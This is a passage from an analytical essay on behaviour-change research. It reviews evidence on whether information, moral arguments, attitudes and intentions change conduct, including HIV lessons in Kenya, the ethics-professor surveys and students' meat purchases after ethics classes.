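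For most of the individual targets in the review, correlations also suggest larger effects than programmes produce. Javier Granados Samayoa, one of the reviewers, thinks teaching appeals to people because it seems straightforward: "you think x and therefore you do y." In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Groundbreaking Analysis Unveils Secrets to Predicting and Changing Human Behavior*, he explains that many other conditions have to be met before anyone acts on a belief. He and his colleagues therefore advise governments to remove obstacles instead. They say the American COVID-19 campaign, which tried to increase confidence in the vaccine, would have done better to make vaccination easier.

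### What the average can hide

A blog post with almost the same title as the review, *Determinants of behavior and their efficacy as targets of behavioral change interventions*, objects that the review pools programmes with little in common. For example, knowledge might matter more for a one-time action than for a habit, and a single average hides the difference. The post also objects that the reviewers did not formally assess the quality of the meta-analyses, and that journals prefer to publish positive results.

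The concern about pooling is sound, but the concern about publication bias does little to support the view that knowledge changes conduct. The reviewers excluded meta-analyses with extreme publication bias, and any remaining bias would probably exaggerate the already small effect of teaching. Publication bias could still distort the ranking if it were worse for some targets than for others.

The pooling is most awkward in the top category, "access", which includes alcohol taxes, forms that register people as organ donors unless they object, and small business loans. The taxes had a very large effect on drinking (an odds ratio of 5.92), while the loans had no effect on how much control women had over household spending. A tax raises the price of a drink, and a donor form changes what happens to people who do nothing. Their success doesn't show that people ignore reasons, since a higher price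 is a good reason to drink less. A nearby vaccination site also helps mainly people who already have some wish to be vaccinated.

The facts people learn may also have no bearing on the act. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that knowing about alcohol's effects might be irrelevant to people who drink because their friends do. One of their example test questions asks whether contact with a dirty toilet is a common cause of sexually transmitted disease. Knowing that it isn't doesn't help someone decide whether to use a condom.

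The review also assumes that each programme changed what it was meant to change, so a lesson that taught nobody anything still counts as evidence about the effects of knowledge. But failure to teach can't explain every disappointing result. Programmes that encourage pupils to believe that their ability can grow had almost no effect on academic performance (*d* = 0.04) even in the experiments that did change what the pupils believed.

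Knowledge may be necessary to change behaviour but not sufficient. The preprint *Nuancing “Knowledge” as a Target for Behavior Change Interventions* argues that people need to know about a recommended behaviour but often need other things too, such as confidence that they can manage it. Albarracín and colleagues accept part of this, saying that people who have never heard of a behaviour should get some basic information about it.

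Even when people need to know something before they will act, teaching it has little effect if most of them already know it. Suppose 900 people in a group of 1,000 already know that a vaccine is free. A perfect lesson can inform only the other 100, and if one in five of them gets vaccinated as a result, that is 20 people, or 2% of the group. If only 290 had known, the same lesson would inform 710 people and lead 142 of them to get vaccinated. An evaluator would judge the first lesson a failure and the second a success, even though the newly informed people responded at the same rate in both groups.

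### Two lessons about HIV in Kenya

Dupas (2011), in *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information*, compared two ways of teaching teenagers about the risk of HIV. The experiment covered 328 primary schools in western Kenya. In a random half, officials and a charity trained three teachers per school to teach the government's HIV course. The course explained how the virus spreads and urged pupils to avoid sex until marriage. It did not mention condoms, and it treated all sex outside marriage as equally risky.

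In 71 of the schools, again picked at random, someone from the charity gave a single 40-minute lesson to the final-year pupils, who were about 15. The pupils watched and discussed a ten-minute cartoon about "sugar daddies", older men who give girls money and presents. The visitor also wrote on the blackboard the HIV rates by age and sex in a nearby city, which were 4% for boys aged 15 to 19 and 28% for men aged 25 to 29. Before the lesson, only 29% of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to be infected than teenage boys.

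Dupas used pregnancy as the main measure of unprotected sex, because people often misreport what they do in private. The following year, assistants went back to each school, read out the names of the former pupils, and asked the younger children, many of them siblings or neighbours, which of the girls had a baby or were expecting one. When the researchers checked a sample of girls at home, these reports were right about nine times in ten.

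In schools that did not get the lesson about older men, 5.4% of the girls had become pregnant or had a child. The lesson reduced this by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, or 28%. The estimate is rather uncertain, because a difference at least this large would turn up by chance between 5% and 10% of the time if the lesson had no effect. The government's course had no detectable effect on pregnancies, although it led teachers to talk about HIV more often and pupils to score higher in tests on the subject.

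Dupas estimates that for every 100 pregnancies in the comparison schools, there were about 72 in the schools where pupils had the lesson. All of the estimated reduction came from pregnancies with men more than five years older than the girls, which fell from 48 to 18. Pregnancies with boys nearer the girls' own age went from 52 to 54. These figures depend on interviews about only 134 girls, and the true fall in pregnancies with older men could be anywhere from 29% to 92%.

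The two lessons differed in more than the facts they taught. A visitor gave one and the pupils' own teachers gave the other, and the infection rates on the blackboard came from a city with more HIV than most of Kenya. Both differences might have made the visitor's lesson more frightening. But Dupas points out that a general fear of HIV would not lead girls to exchange older partners for younger ones, which is what they seem to have done. The cartoon is harder to discount as an explanation, because it portrayed older men as predators without mentioning HIV and so gave girls a reason to avoid them unrelated to infection rates.

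Among girls who went on to secondary school, about 29% of those who had been in the lesson said they had had sex, compared with 19% of the others. Some of this difference may be because girls who had the lesson answered more honestly, since the same charity ran the lesson and the survey and they had already met its staff. But the lesson also showed that boys their own age were unlikely to have HIV, which gave girls who had abstained because they thought all men were equally dangerous less reason to abstain.

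This lesson had a "negligible" effect by the bands that Albarracín and colleagues use. A fall from 5.4% to 3.9% has an odds ratio of about 0.71, which is as strong as 1.41 in the other direction and just under the 1.44 at which the "small" band begins. The success in Kenya therefore conflicts less with the review's verdict on knowledge than it seems to. Even a "negligible" effect can be worth having when a lesson is this cheap. Dupas puts the cost at $98 for each pregnancy with an older man that the lesson prevented.

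### What boys in the Dominican Republic thought school was worth

Economists often treat schooling as an investment, which a family makes if the extra future wages seem worth the cost. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, asked whether teenagers know how large those extra wages are. A survey of 1,500 households in the Dominican Republic found that men aged 30 to 40 who had finished secondary school earned about 4,480 pesos a month, about 1,300 pesos (41%) more than men who had stopped after primary school.

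The 2,250 boys in the study were in the last year of compulsory schooling, and most Dominican pupils went no further. On average, the boys expected secondary school to add only 329 pesos a month to their earnings, and 42% expected it to add nothing. Most said they had learned about wages from people they knew in their community. Jensen suggests this could mislead them, since a boy in a poor district may know hardly anyone who earns more because of their education.

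At a random half of the schools, the interviewers ended by telling each boy the real averages twice. Four to six months later, these boys had raised their estimate of what secondary school would add by 366 pesos more than the other boys had. Their average estimate was now 765 pesos, still far below the 1,300 they had heard, and only 54% had raised their estimate. Others may have forgotten the figures or decided that national averages did not apply to them.

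The new information kept some boys in school. In the first year, 59% of those who had heard the figures returned, compared with 55% of the rest, although this difference could be due to chance. Over four years, the boys who had heard the figures completed an average of 0.20 more years of school, as if one in five had stayed an extra year and the others had not changed what they did. Of those who had heard the figures, 32% finished secondary school, compared with 30% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

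Jensen measured the boys' beliefs separately from what they did, as a fair test of Godwin requires. Richer and poorer boys accepted the news to about the same degree, but only the richer boys acted on it. Boys in families above the median income raised their estimates by 386 pesos and completed an extra 0.33 years of school. Boys in families below it raised their estimates by 344 pesos but completed only 0.04 extra years, which is indistinguishable from none.

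Jensen's explanation is that poor families could neither afford more schooling nor borrow to pay for it. This is plausible, but the study wasn't designed to compare rich and poor, and the two groups differ in more than money. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests in its summary *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education* that the poorest children may also need help with the costs. If Jensen is right, the poorer boys don't give much support to Malthus's view either, since a boy who thinks school would pay but leaves because his family needs his wages isn't acting against his own judgment.

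The study is also an exception to the pattern in which correlations exaggerate what programmes can do. Among boys who were not given the information, each extra 1,000 pesos that a boy expected to gain from secondary school was associated with 0.37 more years of schooling. The experiment implies an effect of 0.63 years, if the information affected schooling only by changing those expectations. That estimate is imprecise and the true figure could match the correlation, but it gives no sign that the correlation was spurious.

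### Four conditions

Dupas describes a controlled experiment in Bangladesh by Malgosia Madajewicz and colleagues (2007), in which households were more likely to switch to another well after learning that their own contained an unsafe amount of arsenic. Similarly, in India, Jyotsna Jalan and E. Somanathan (2008) told randomly chosen households that their drinking water was contaminated, which made them more likely to start purifying it.

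The successful lessons in Kenya, the Dominican Republic, Bangladesh and India seem to have four things in common. The fact was new to most of the people who heard it, and it helped them choose between options they faced. A better option was within their means, and it helped them get something they already wanted. These conditions fit the cases well, but the evidence that they matter is much stronger for some than for others.

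The best evidence suggests that a fact must bear on a choice to change what people do. The two Kenyan lessons concerned the same virus and were assigned to schools at random. The government's course advised pupils only to avoid sex, so a girl who was not going to follow that advice learned nothing about how to be safer. The lesson on older men taught her which partners were most dangerous. American research also supports this. According to a review by Douglas Kirby (2008) that Dupas cites, most programmes that teach only abstinence do not delay sex, while about two-thirds of those that also explain how to reduce the risks seem to delay it and increase condom use. The water studies are consistent with this too, because a warning about a family's own well tells them what to do, while a warning about the region's wells would not.

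Jensen's comparison of richer and poorer boys is the main evidence that people need an option they can afford. In Kenya, girls could choose a classmate instead of an older partner, but older men had more money to give and were much more likely to marry a girl who became pregnant. Some girls may have kept an older partner for those reasons, knowing the risk. Neither study randomly varied what people had to give up to take the better option, so this condition is only partly tested.

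The idea that a fact must be new to change conduct is mostly an inference. It is almost true by definition, since nobody can learn what they already know. If it is right, the people who were most mistaken beforehand should also change their conduct most. Dupas could not check this because the survey of what pupils knew before the lesson was anonymous. Pupils in the government's course learned things about HIV but became pregnant as often as before, so new knowledge isn't enough by itself.

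Information may also sometimes fail to change behavior because people have already heard it. Dupas says that research in the United States often finds information alone ineffective, and cites a study of food choices as an example. Americans have heard a great deal about diet, so they may not learn much from another leaflet. This is a guess, and it can't explain every failure, because people who haven't heard the message before can also fail to act on it.

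TheIDea that acting has to serve the person's own aims has the least direct evidence. The Dominican boys wanted higher wages, and 87% of the pregnancies in the Kenyan comparison schools were unwanted. By contrast, someone who gives up flying to limit climate change bears the whole burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit, and education about climate change has very little effect. Hume would have predicted this, and Malthus's drinker may likewise not care enough about society to stop. But climate lessons differ from the others in many ways, and none of these experiments taught people the same fact while varying who would benefit. Information also hardly affects vaccination, even though vaccination protects the person who gets it.

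When these conditions hold, people act on the information, but they may not do what a reformer hoped. Some of the Kenyan girls apparently started having sex because they learned that boys their own age were fairly safe. Jensen mentions a 1990 study by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, which found that people overestimate the risk of lung cancer from smoking and that this error discourages them from smoking. If that is still true, telling people the actual risk could lead more of them to smoke.

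The larger difficulty is that the four conditions come from a handful of experiments whose results were already known. If a lesson fails, researchers can nearly always say that the fact wasn't new enough or the alternative wasn't cheap enough. Godwin explained away the drunkard in much the same way, inferring from the man's drinking that he must have thought it best. To avoid this, researchers would have to state in advance whose conduct a fact should change. In the Dominican Republic, they could record what each boy expects to earn, then randomly assign boys to hear the real wages, receive help with school costs, get both, or get neither. If the four conditions are correct, the wage figures alone should have little effect on poor boys but much more when combined with the money, and the boys who had underestimated wages most should respond most strongly.

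## Do moral arguments make people behave better?

A Kenyan girl who avoided an older partner after learning about HIV was protecting herself. Acting on a moral argument usually means giving something up for someone else, such as money, time or a meal one would have enjoyed. Moral arguments are therefore a hard test of Godwin's view that anyone who clearly saw that the general good came first would act accordingly. Researchers have compared people who study moral arguments for a living with similar people who don't, and have also taught students a moral argument and then looked at what the students bought.

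### Professors of ethics

For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 573 professors in five American states. Of these, 198 specialised in ethics, 208 specialised in other areas of philosophy, and 167 worked in other departments. The professors rated various acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own conduct. Because people can easily shade a general answer, the researchers often added a more specific question. For example, they asked how many times a week the professors ate the meat of mammals, and also whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal.

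The table covers four subjects on which ethicists had stricter standards than professors outside philosophy. All the conduct in it is self-reported.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating mammals' meat bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Called giving 10% of income to charity good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
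| Average share of income given, among givers | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Called giving blood good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Called it bad not to have an organ donor mark on one's driving licence | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had the mark | 68% | 65% | 69% |

Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked some conduct directly. According to state records, ethicists voted 1.09 times a year, other philosophers 1.12 times and other professors 1.11 times. The researchers sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Of the professors who received all three, ethicists answered an average of 1.9, other philosophers 1.8 and other professors 1.9. The researchers also offered half of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the survey. Among ethicists, 59% responded with or without the offer, while among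 other philosophers, 67% responded with it and 59% without it.

The emails also show how unreliable self-report can be. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% replied to all three. Some later said that by "student" they had meant someone whose name they recognised, which may explain part of the gap.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013), Rust and Schwitzgebel say that such findings challenge the idea that intellectual reasoning has substantial power over moral opinion and conduct. The findings on charity, blood and organ donation fit this well, but those on meat are harder to interpret. Among ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Outside philosophy, the figures were 23% and 51%. In both groups, people who called eating meat bad were about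 half as likely to have eaten it at that meal.

Suppose that condemning meat lowers the chance of eating it on a given evening by 26 percentage points. Ethicists were 41 points more likely to condemn it, so they should have been about 11 points less likely to have eaten it (0.41 × 26). The observed gap was 8 points, but with groups of this size, the true gap could be anything from slightly below zero to about 18 points. The survey therefore doesn't show that the ethicists' opinions about meat had no effect on what they ate. But Godwin would have to explain why more than a quarter of the ethicists who called eating meat bad had eaten it the evening before.

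The link between opinion and diet could also run the other way, if people who like meat find reasons to approve of eating it. Schwitzgebel and Rust found a similar pattern in voting. Ethicists voted no more often than anyone else, but their opinion of voting correlated more strongly with how often they voted (*r* = 0.36) than it did among other philosophers (0.14) or other professors (0.01). One explanation is that reflection led the ethicists to adjust their opinions to fit their conduct, without changing how they acted.

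Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again generally behaved no better than their colleagues, though they were more likely to be vegetarian.

Comparisons between professors can't settle whether moral argument improves behavior, because professors choose their own fields. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that ethicists might have behaved worse than other people if training and reflection hadn't brought them up to average. Ethicists may also think about moral questions in their work but no more than anyone else when deciding whether to answer a student's email. All the professors had presumably heard that it is good to vote and to answer students, so ethicists may have had little to learn about either.

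### A class on eating meat

Experiments with students avoid some of these problems. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes in a small class and could watch an 11-minute film promoting vegetarianism. The other students had a similar class on giving to charity.

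The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a philosopher known for arguing against eating meat, expected students to buy less of it. Eric Schwitzgebel, who had found so little difference among the professors, expected no detectable effect.

The researchers obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their campus cards. To separate meals from drinks and snacks, they also looked at purchases of at least $4.99. The share of these that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the other students.

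*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes a follow-up with 730 students in three courses. This time everyone read Rachels, but only about half of the classes watched the film. The researchers found receipts for just 113 of these students and compared those students with 226 others who had not taken the courses. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat before and after the class.

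| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat class | 28% to 25% | 52% to 45% |
| First study, charity class | 28% to 29% | 52% to 52% |
| Follow-up, meat class with film | 30% to 21% | 51% to 37% |
| Follow-up, meat class without film | 30% to 25% | 50% to 47% |
| Follow-up, no class | 31% to 30% | 52% to 53% |

Few students gave up meat altogether. Among 38 students in the first study who had bought little meat after the class, the researchers found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had been vegetarian all along. Most of the change came from many students buying meat slightly less often. For purchases of at least $4.99, the odds ratio was 0.78 in the first study and 0.70 in the follow-up. Both effects are "negligible" on the scale Albarracín and colleagues use, but stronger than the average effect of programmes that teach knowledge.

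The effect showed no sign of fading in the first study, but for most students the receipts cover only a few weeks after the class. The follow-up's receipts end about two months after the class because the COVID-19 pandemic prevented the researchers from collecting more. The receipts also cover only what students bought on campus with their cards, so they can't show whether someone who chose a cheese sandwich at noon had a burger off campus that evening.

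In a similar experiment, according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2020) followed 215 students in ten economics classes at Occidental College for a full academic year. Half of the classes heard a talk of about 55 minutes on the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, while the other half heard about economic inequality. The study covered 49,289 lunches and dinners. In the first group, the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54% just after the talk, but by Schwitzgebel and colleagues' account it slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. In the other group, which had bought more meat from the start, the share stayed between 65% and 67%.

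This talk gave students a selfish reason to eat less meat as well as a moral one, so the experiment can't show that the moral reason had any effect. Rachels's argument is a better test because it appeals mainly to the interests of animals.

### How much of the change came from the argument?

If the argument worked as Godwin imagined, it convinced students that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, and they therefore bought less of it. In the follow-up, the share who agreed that it was unethical did rise, from 37% to 54%. But students who agreed didn't buy much less meat after the class than the rest did. Meat was in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for the others.

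These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the change of opinion contributed. If agreeing lowers the meat share of a student's purchases by 6 points, then bringing another 17% of students to agree lowers the average by about 1 point (0.17 × 6). The actual fall was nearly 7 points. For purchases of at least $4.99, by the same calculation, the change of opinion accounts for about 2.5 points of a 9-point fall. It therefore seems to account for only a small part of the fall in either case.

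The estimate may be too low, because ticking "agree" is a crude measure of conviction. The class may also have affected students who already agreed. A student who thought factory farming was wrong, but rarely thought about it at lunch, might have started to remember it in the queue. Schwitzgebel and colleagues similarly suggest that some students turned an old belief into a definite plan, such as choosing the vegetarian dish the next day. Godwin could accept either explanation, since he said a truth governs conduct only while people have it in mind.

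He would have more trouble with the students who agreed and kept buying meat, which was in 35% of their purchases of at least $4.99. They are closer to the people Malthus described than Trump's supporters were, since they had stated a moral judgment against what they were doing. But a student can think a burger is unethical and still think it's worth buying, all things considered, and not every burger comes from a factory farm. Their purchases don't refute motivational internalism either, because it implies only that these students felt some reluctance.

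The film may explain part of the fall in meat purchases. Its footage from factory farms could put someone off meat without changing their beliefs. In the follow-up, students in the classes with and without the film ended up with nearly the same opinions, but meat purchases fell more with the film, especially purchases of at least $4.99. If this difference is real, the film changed conduct through something other than stated opinion. The numbers are too small to be sure. Without the film, the fall across all purchases was only just statistically significant, and the fall in purchases of at least $4.99 could easily be due to chance.

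The teachers' example seems to matter less. All the teaching assistants who led the meat classes in the first study were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, but most of those in the follow-up were not vegetarians. In the follow-up, meat purchases fell from 28% to 23% among the non-vegetarians' students and from 30% to 23% among the vegetarians' students. Individual teachers may still have affected the results. In the first study, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. Only nine assistants taught the meat classes, so the results depend heavily on a few people.

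Students may also have influenced one another. At the end of each class in the follow-up, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first study that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger role.

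The pledge may also explain part of the fall in purchases, even in the classes without the film. Every student in the follow-up's meat classes had the chance to make it, and the announcement told them that the researchers were interested in their food choices, so feeling watched may have contributed too. The comparison students received neither the offer nor the announcement. The pledge lasted only a day, but a student who enjoyed one vegetarian lunch might well have bought more on later days.

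Selective reporting is a smaller worry here than in much of psychology. In the first study, the researchers couldn't register their analysis of the receipts in advance because they didn't yet know what the data would look like, but they did so for the follow-up. They also reported a test from the first study that showed no effect. They gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 90% of the purchases contained meat whichever class the students had taken. This is consistent with the receipts, because an odds ratio of 0.78 would lower a 90% rate only to about 88%, and 373 vouchers were too few to detect a difference that small.

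The choice of topic is a bigger limitation. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because they had heard of students changing their diets after such classes. They knew of no published experiments on any other topic that directly measured students' behavior outside the classroom after studying philosophy at university. If other teachers tried the same thing with honesty or kindness and found no effect, they may never have published the result. The experiments are good evidence that a class containing a moral argument *can* change conduct, but they are little evidence of whether it usually does.

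### Giving money away

Eating less meat is a fairly easy way to act on a moral argument, because a student can choose another dish at the same counter, often for less money. Giving to charity means giving up money without getting a substitute for it.

Students in the first study's charity class read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards, they were no more likely than students in the meat class to condemn luxury spending, and they expressed less intention to avoid it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that they may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up. Singer also counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as luxury, so the word may have had a broader meaning for students who had just read him. The two classes had the same format, so discussing a moral argument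 with a teacher for 50 minutes clearly doesn't always persuade people.

The researchers didn't record what these students gave. An earlier review, Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), covers two economics studies of donations to student charities and two laboratory studies of honesty. Together, they suggest that ethics teaching has no overall effect on conduct, but Schwitzgebel considers the research too limited to support much of a conclusion. People do sometimes give after someone has tried to persuade them, as they did after talking with AI systems, but a persuasive conversation contains more than argument.

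### Testing the argument itself

To isolate the argument's effect, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They could randomly assign students to read one of four texts alone, without a teacher, a discussion, a film or a pledge. One text would give the facts about factory farms and argue from them that eating the meat is wrong. Another would give the same facts without the argument. A third would vividly describe a single animal's suffering without arguing for anything, and a fourth would cover an unrelated subject. If students who read the argument bought less meat than students who read only the facts, researchers could attribute the difference to the reasoning.

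The researchers would also need to ask students privately what they believed, some time before looking at their purchases and in a separate study, so that the questions didn't serve as a reminder. They would have to track what students ate off campus too, preferably for a year or more.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculated that they needed about 6,800 purchases by 243 students in the meat classes for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%. They got 2,828 purchases by 113 students. If the argument accounts for half of such an effect, detecting its share would take about four times as many purchases, because doubling the precision requires four times as much data.

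Godwin said that *sound* reasoning changes what people do, so testing his claim requires one more comparison. Some students could read an argument that reaches the same conclusion and is equally well written, but contains a serious mistake. If they gave up as much meat as the students who read the sound argument, argument would have changed their conduct, but its soundness would have made no difference.

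## How well do attitudes and intentions predict action?

Students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical still bought it fairly often. Psychologists have studied such mismatches since the 1930s, usually by measuring people's attitudes or intentions and checking how well these predict what they do. Neither is the same as conviction, since someone can dislike smoking, or intend to stop, without understanding the case against it. But a truth usually has to affect people's attitudes or intentions before it affects what they do, so a weak link between these and action would limit how much knowing a truth can change conduct.

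### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

*Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017), a comic strip, recounts how the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with two Chinese students in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was common there. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not. At least 117 of those 118 had therefore already served Chinese guests.

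About half of the places never replied, but this can't explain the result. Even if all 123 had said yes, 118 of the 251 places (47%) would still have said no.

The study has more serious flaws. An owner or manager may have answered the letter, while a waiter or desk clerk had served the couple. If so, the difference between the reply and the service is between two people, not between one person's words and acts. An owner who read about "members of the Chinese race" may also have pictured a stereotype, whereas the staff met two particular students travelling with a white American. And it is easier to refuse someone by letter than at the front desk, where a refusal loses a sale and may start an argument.

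LaPiere's results also can't show whether attitudes affected service. Almost every place gave the same answer and almost every place served the couple, so he couldn't check whether the more hostile owners were more likely to refuse.

Dockery and Bedeian argue in *Attitudes versus actions* (1989) that psychologists have misread LaPiere's study. In their view, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, so LaPiere found a gap between true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures, not between attitudes and behaviour. This is a fair warning about questionnaires, but if an attitude is just a tendency to act, people's conduct will match their attitudes more or less by definition, as it did for Godwin's drunkard.

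### Matching the attitude to the act

In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. At 0.30, differences in attitude account for only 9% of the differences in behaviour (0.30 squared). Albarracín and colleagues cite a late-1970s review of 54 studies of general attitudes, which found no significant link with behaviour in 25 studies and correlations that seldom exceeded 0.40 in the rest.

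Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that researchers had often compared things that did not match. They argued that a general attitude should not be expected to predict one specific act. To predict a particular act, researchers should ask about that act, in the same setting and over the same period.

*Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science*, a review of research on how health services adopt new treatments, gives the example that people's attitudes towards doctors don't predict whether they get a flu vaccine. Someone who admires their doctor may skip the vaccine because they think flu is trivial, while someone who distrusts doctors may get it to protect their grandmother. A researcher could predict this better by asking people how they feel about getting a flu vaccine this autumn.

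In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about their attitudes to contraception and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. The more specific the attitude, the better it predicted use. Attitudes to birth control in general hardly predicted it (*r* = 0.08). The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it in the next two years.

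General attitudes can still predict a general pattern of behaviour. Suppose that concern for the environment has a correlation of 0.2 with each of ten acts, such as recycling and cycling to work, and that any two of the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. If the acts vary equally, the correlation between concern and the total of all ten is

(10 × 0.2) / √(10 + 10 × 9 × 0.1) = 2 / √19 ≈ 0.46

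Each act depends on many things besides concern, such as whether someone lives near a cycle path. These partly cancel out when the researcher adds the acts together, so the influence of concern is easier to see.

A closely matched question may mostly measure what a person is already doing. A woman who already takes the pill, for example, will probably favour taking it for the next two years. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a 2025 review of a theory that Ajzen developed, reports that individual studies support the matching principle but that meta-analyses of the theory have yet to test it.

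The principle also gives little support to Godwin's view. Reformers mostly teach general truths, such as that drunkenness ruins families. If Ajzen and Fishbein are right, someone's opinion of drunkenness will be a poor predictor of whether he has a third glass tonight. Aristotle describes the same problem in a man who knows that dry food is good for people but doesn't connect this with the food in front of him.

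### What strengthens the link

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, summarise meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. Across 426 studies, the average correlation was 0.30, which is at the top of the range that Wicker found.

Much of this link reflects what people were already doing. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.14. That is the better figure for anyone who hopes to change conduct, although it may be slightly too low because people tend to answer questions about past and later behaviour in a similar way, which makes past behaviour look like a better predictor than it is.

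How people feel about doing something predicts their behaviour better than whether they think it is good for them. Attitudes about whether an act is pleasant have a correlation of 0.30 with behaviour, compared with 0.19 for attitudes about whether it is beneficial. When researchers consider both together and allow for past behaviour, only the pleasantness of the act still predicts what people do. Someone who knows that running is healthy but finds it miserable is less likely to take it up than someone who enjoys it, and reading about heart disease does not make running more enjoyable.

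Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people hold them firmly. Conner and Norman list factors such as how easily the attitude comes to mind, how certain people are of it, how much they know about the subject, and whether they see it as a moral matter. Mixed feelings weaken the link. Many of these features may matter because they make an attitude last. In a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, attitudes were better predictors when people considered them important, even after the researchers allowed for how stable the attitudes were. When the researchers also allowed for past behaviour, however, stability seemed to explain the advantage.

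It is partly common sense that stable attitudes predict action better, because an opinion that someone drops in May can't explain what she does in June. But the finding supports Godwin's advice to make good reasons a matter of habit. Knowledge may also have a second role, since people who know more about a subject tend to act more consistently with their attitudes, though this is only a correlation.

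### Why correlations overstate the power of intentions

Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do. Conner and Norman put the average correlation between intention and behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies, while McDermott (2016) cites an older average of 0.53. Allowing for past behaviour lowers the correlation to 0.22, so habit may explain part of it. For example, a woman who has run every Sunday for ten years will intend to run next Sunday and do it, but her intention may add little to her habit.

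Besides habit, another reason for caution is that people may intend only what they expect to be able to do, so money, health or free time may produce both the intention and the act. Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well a factor predicts behaviour doesn't show how much changing that factor would change behaviour.

Randomised experiments give a better idea of how much intentions affect action. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that changed people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36. If half of the comparison group performed an act, an effect of 0.36 would mean that about 66% of the group whose intentions were changed did too.

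The table lists this alongside three similar analyses that Conner and Norman describe. All of them cover only programmes that had changed people's attitudes or intentions.

| What the programmes changed | Number | Effect on attitude or intention (*d*) | Effect on behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, various behaviours | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Intentions, various behaviours | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
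| Intentions, exercise and healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Intentions, exercise only | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Behaviour changed in every case, but always by less than the attitude or intention. Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 programmes that barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. These programmes may have worked in some other way, for example by teaching skills. If the programmes that did change intentions also got 0.20 of their 0.36 change in behaviour this way, the change in intention accounts for only about 0.16. This is a rough estimate, because nobody assigned programmes to the two sets at random.

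The shortfall in behaviour may also be smaller than it looks. Luck helps some experiments pass the test of having changed intentions, so selecting only those that pass exaggerates the average change in intention. This makes the change in behaviour look smaller by comparison.

The effects on behaviour were larger in the first eleven or twelve weeks than later, and larger when people had more control over the act. They were smaller for things people do often and in the same place, which tend to become habits. Surprisingly, they were larger when researchers measured behaviour objectively than when they relied on self-reports, so it is unlikely that people simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

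### Who fails to act as they intended?

The intention–behaviour gap is the shortfall between what people intend to do and what they then do. A correlation indicates the size of the gap but doesn't distinguish people who intend to act and don't from people who act without having intended to. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) describes how Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran separated these cases in 1998 by sorting people according to both what they intended and what they did.

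| | Acted | Did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Did not intend to act | 40 | 360 | 400 |

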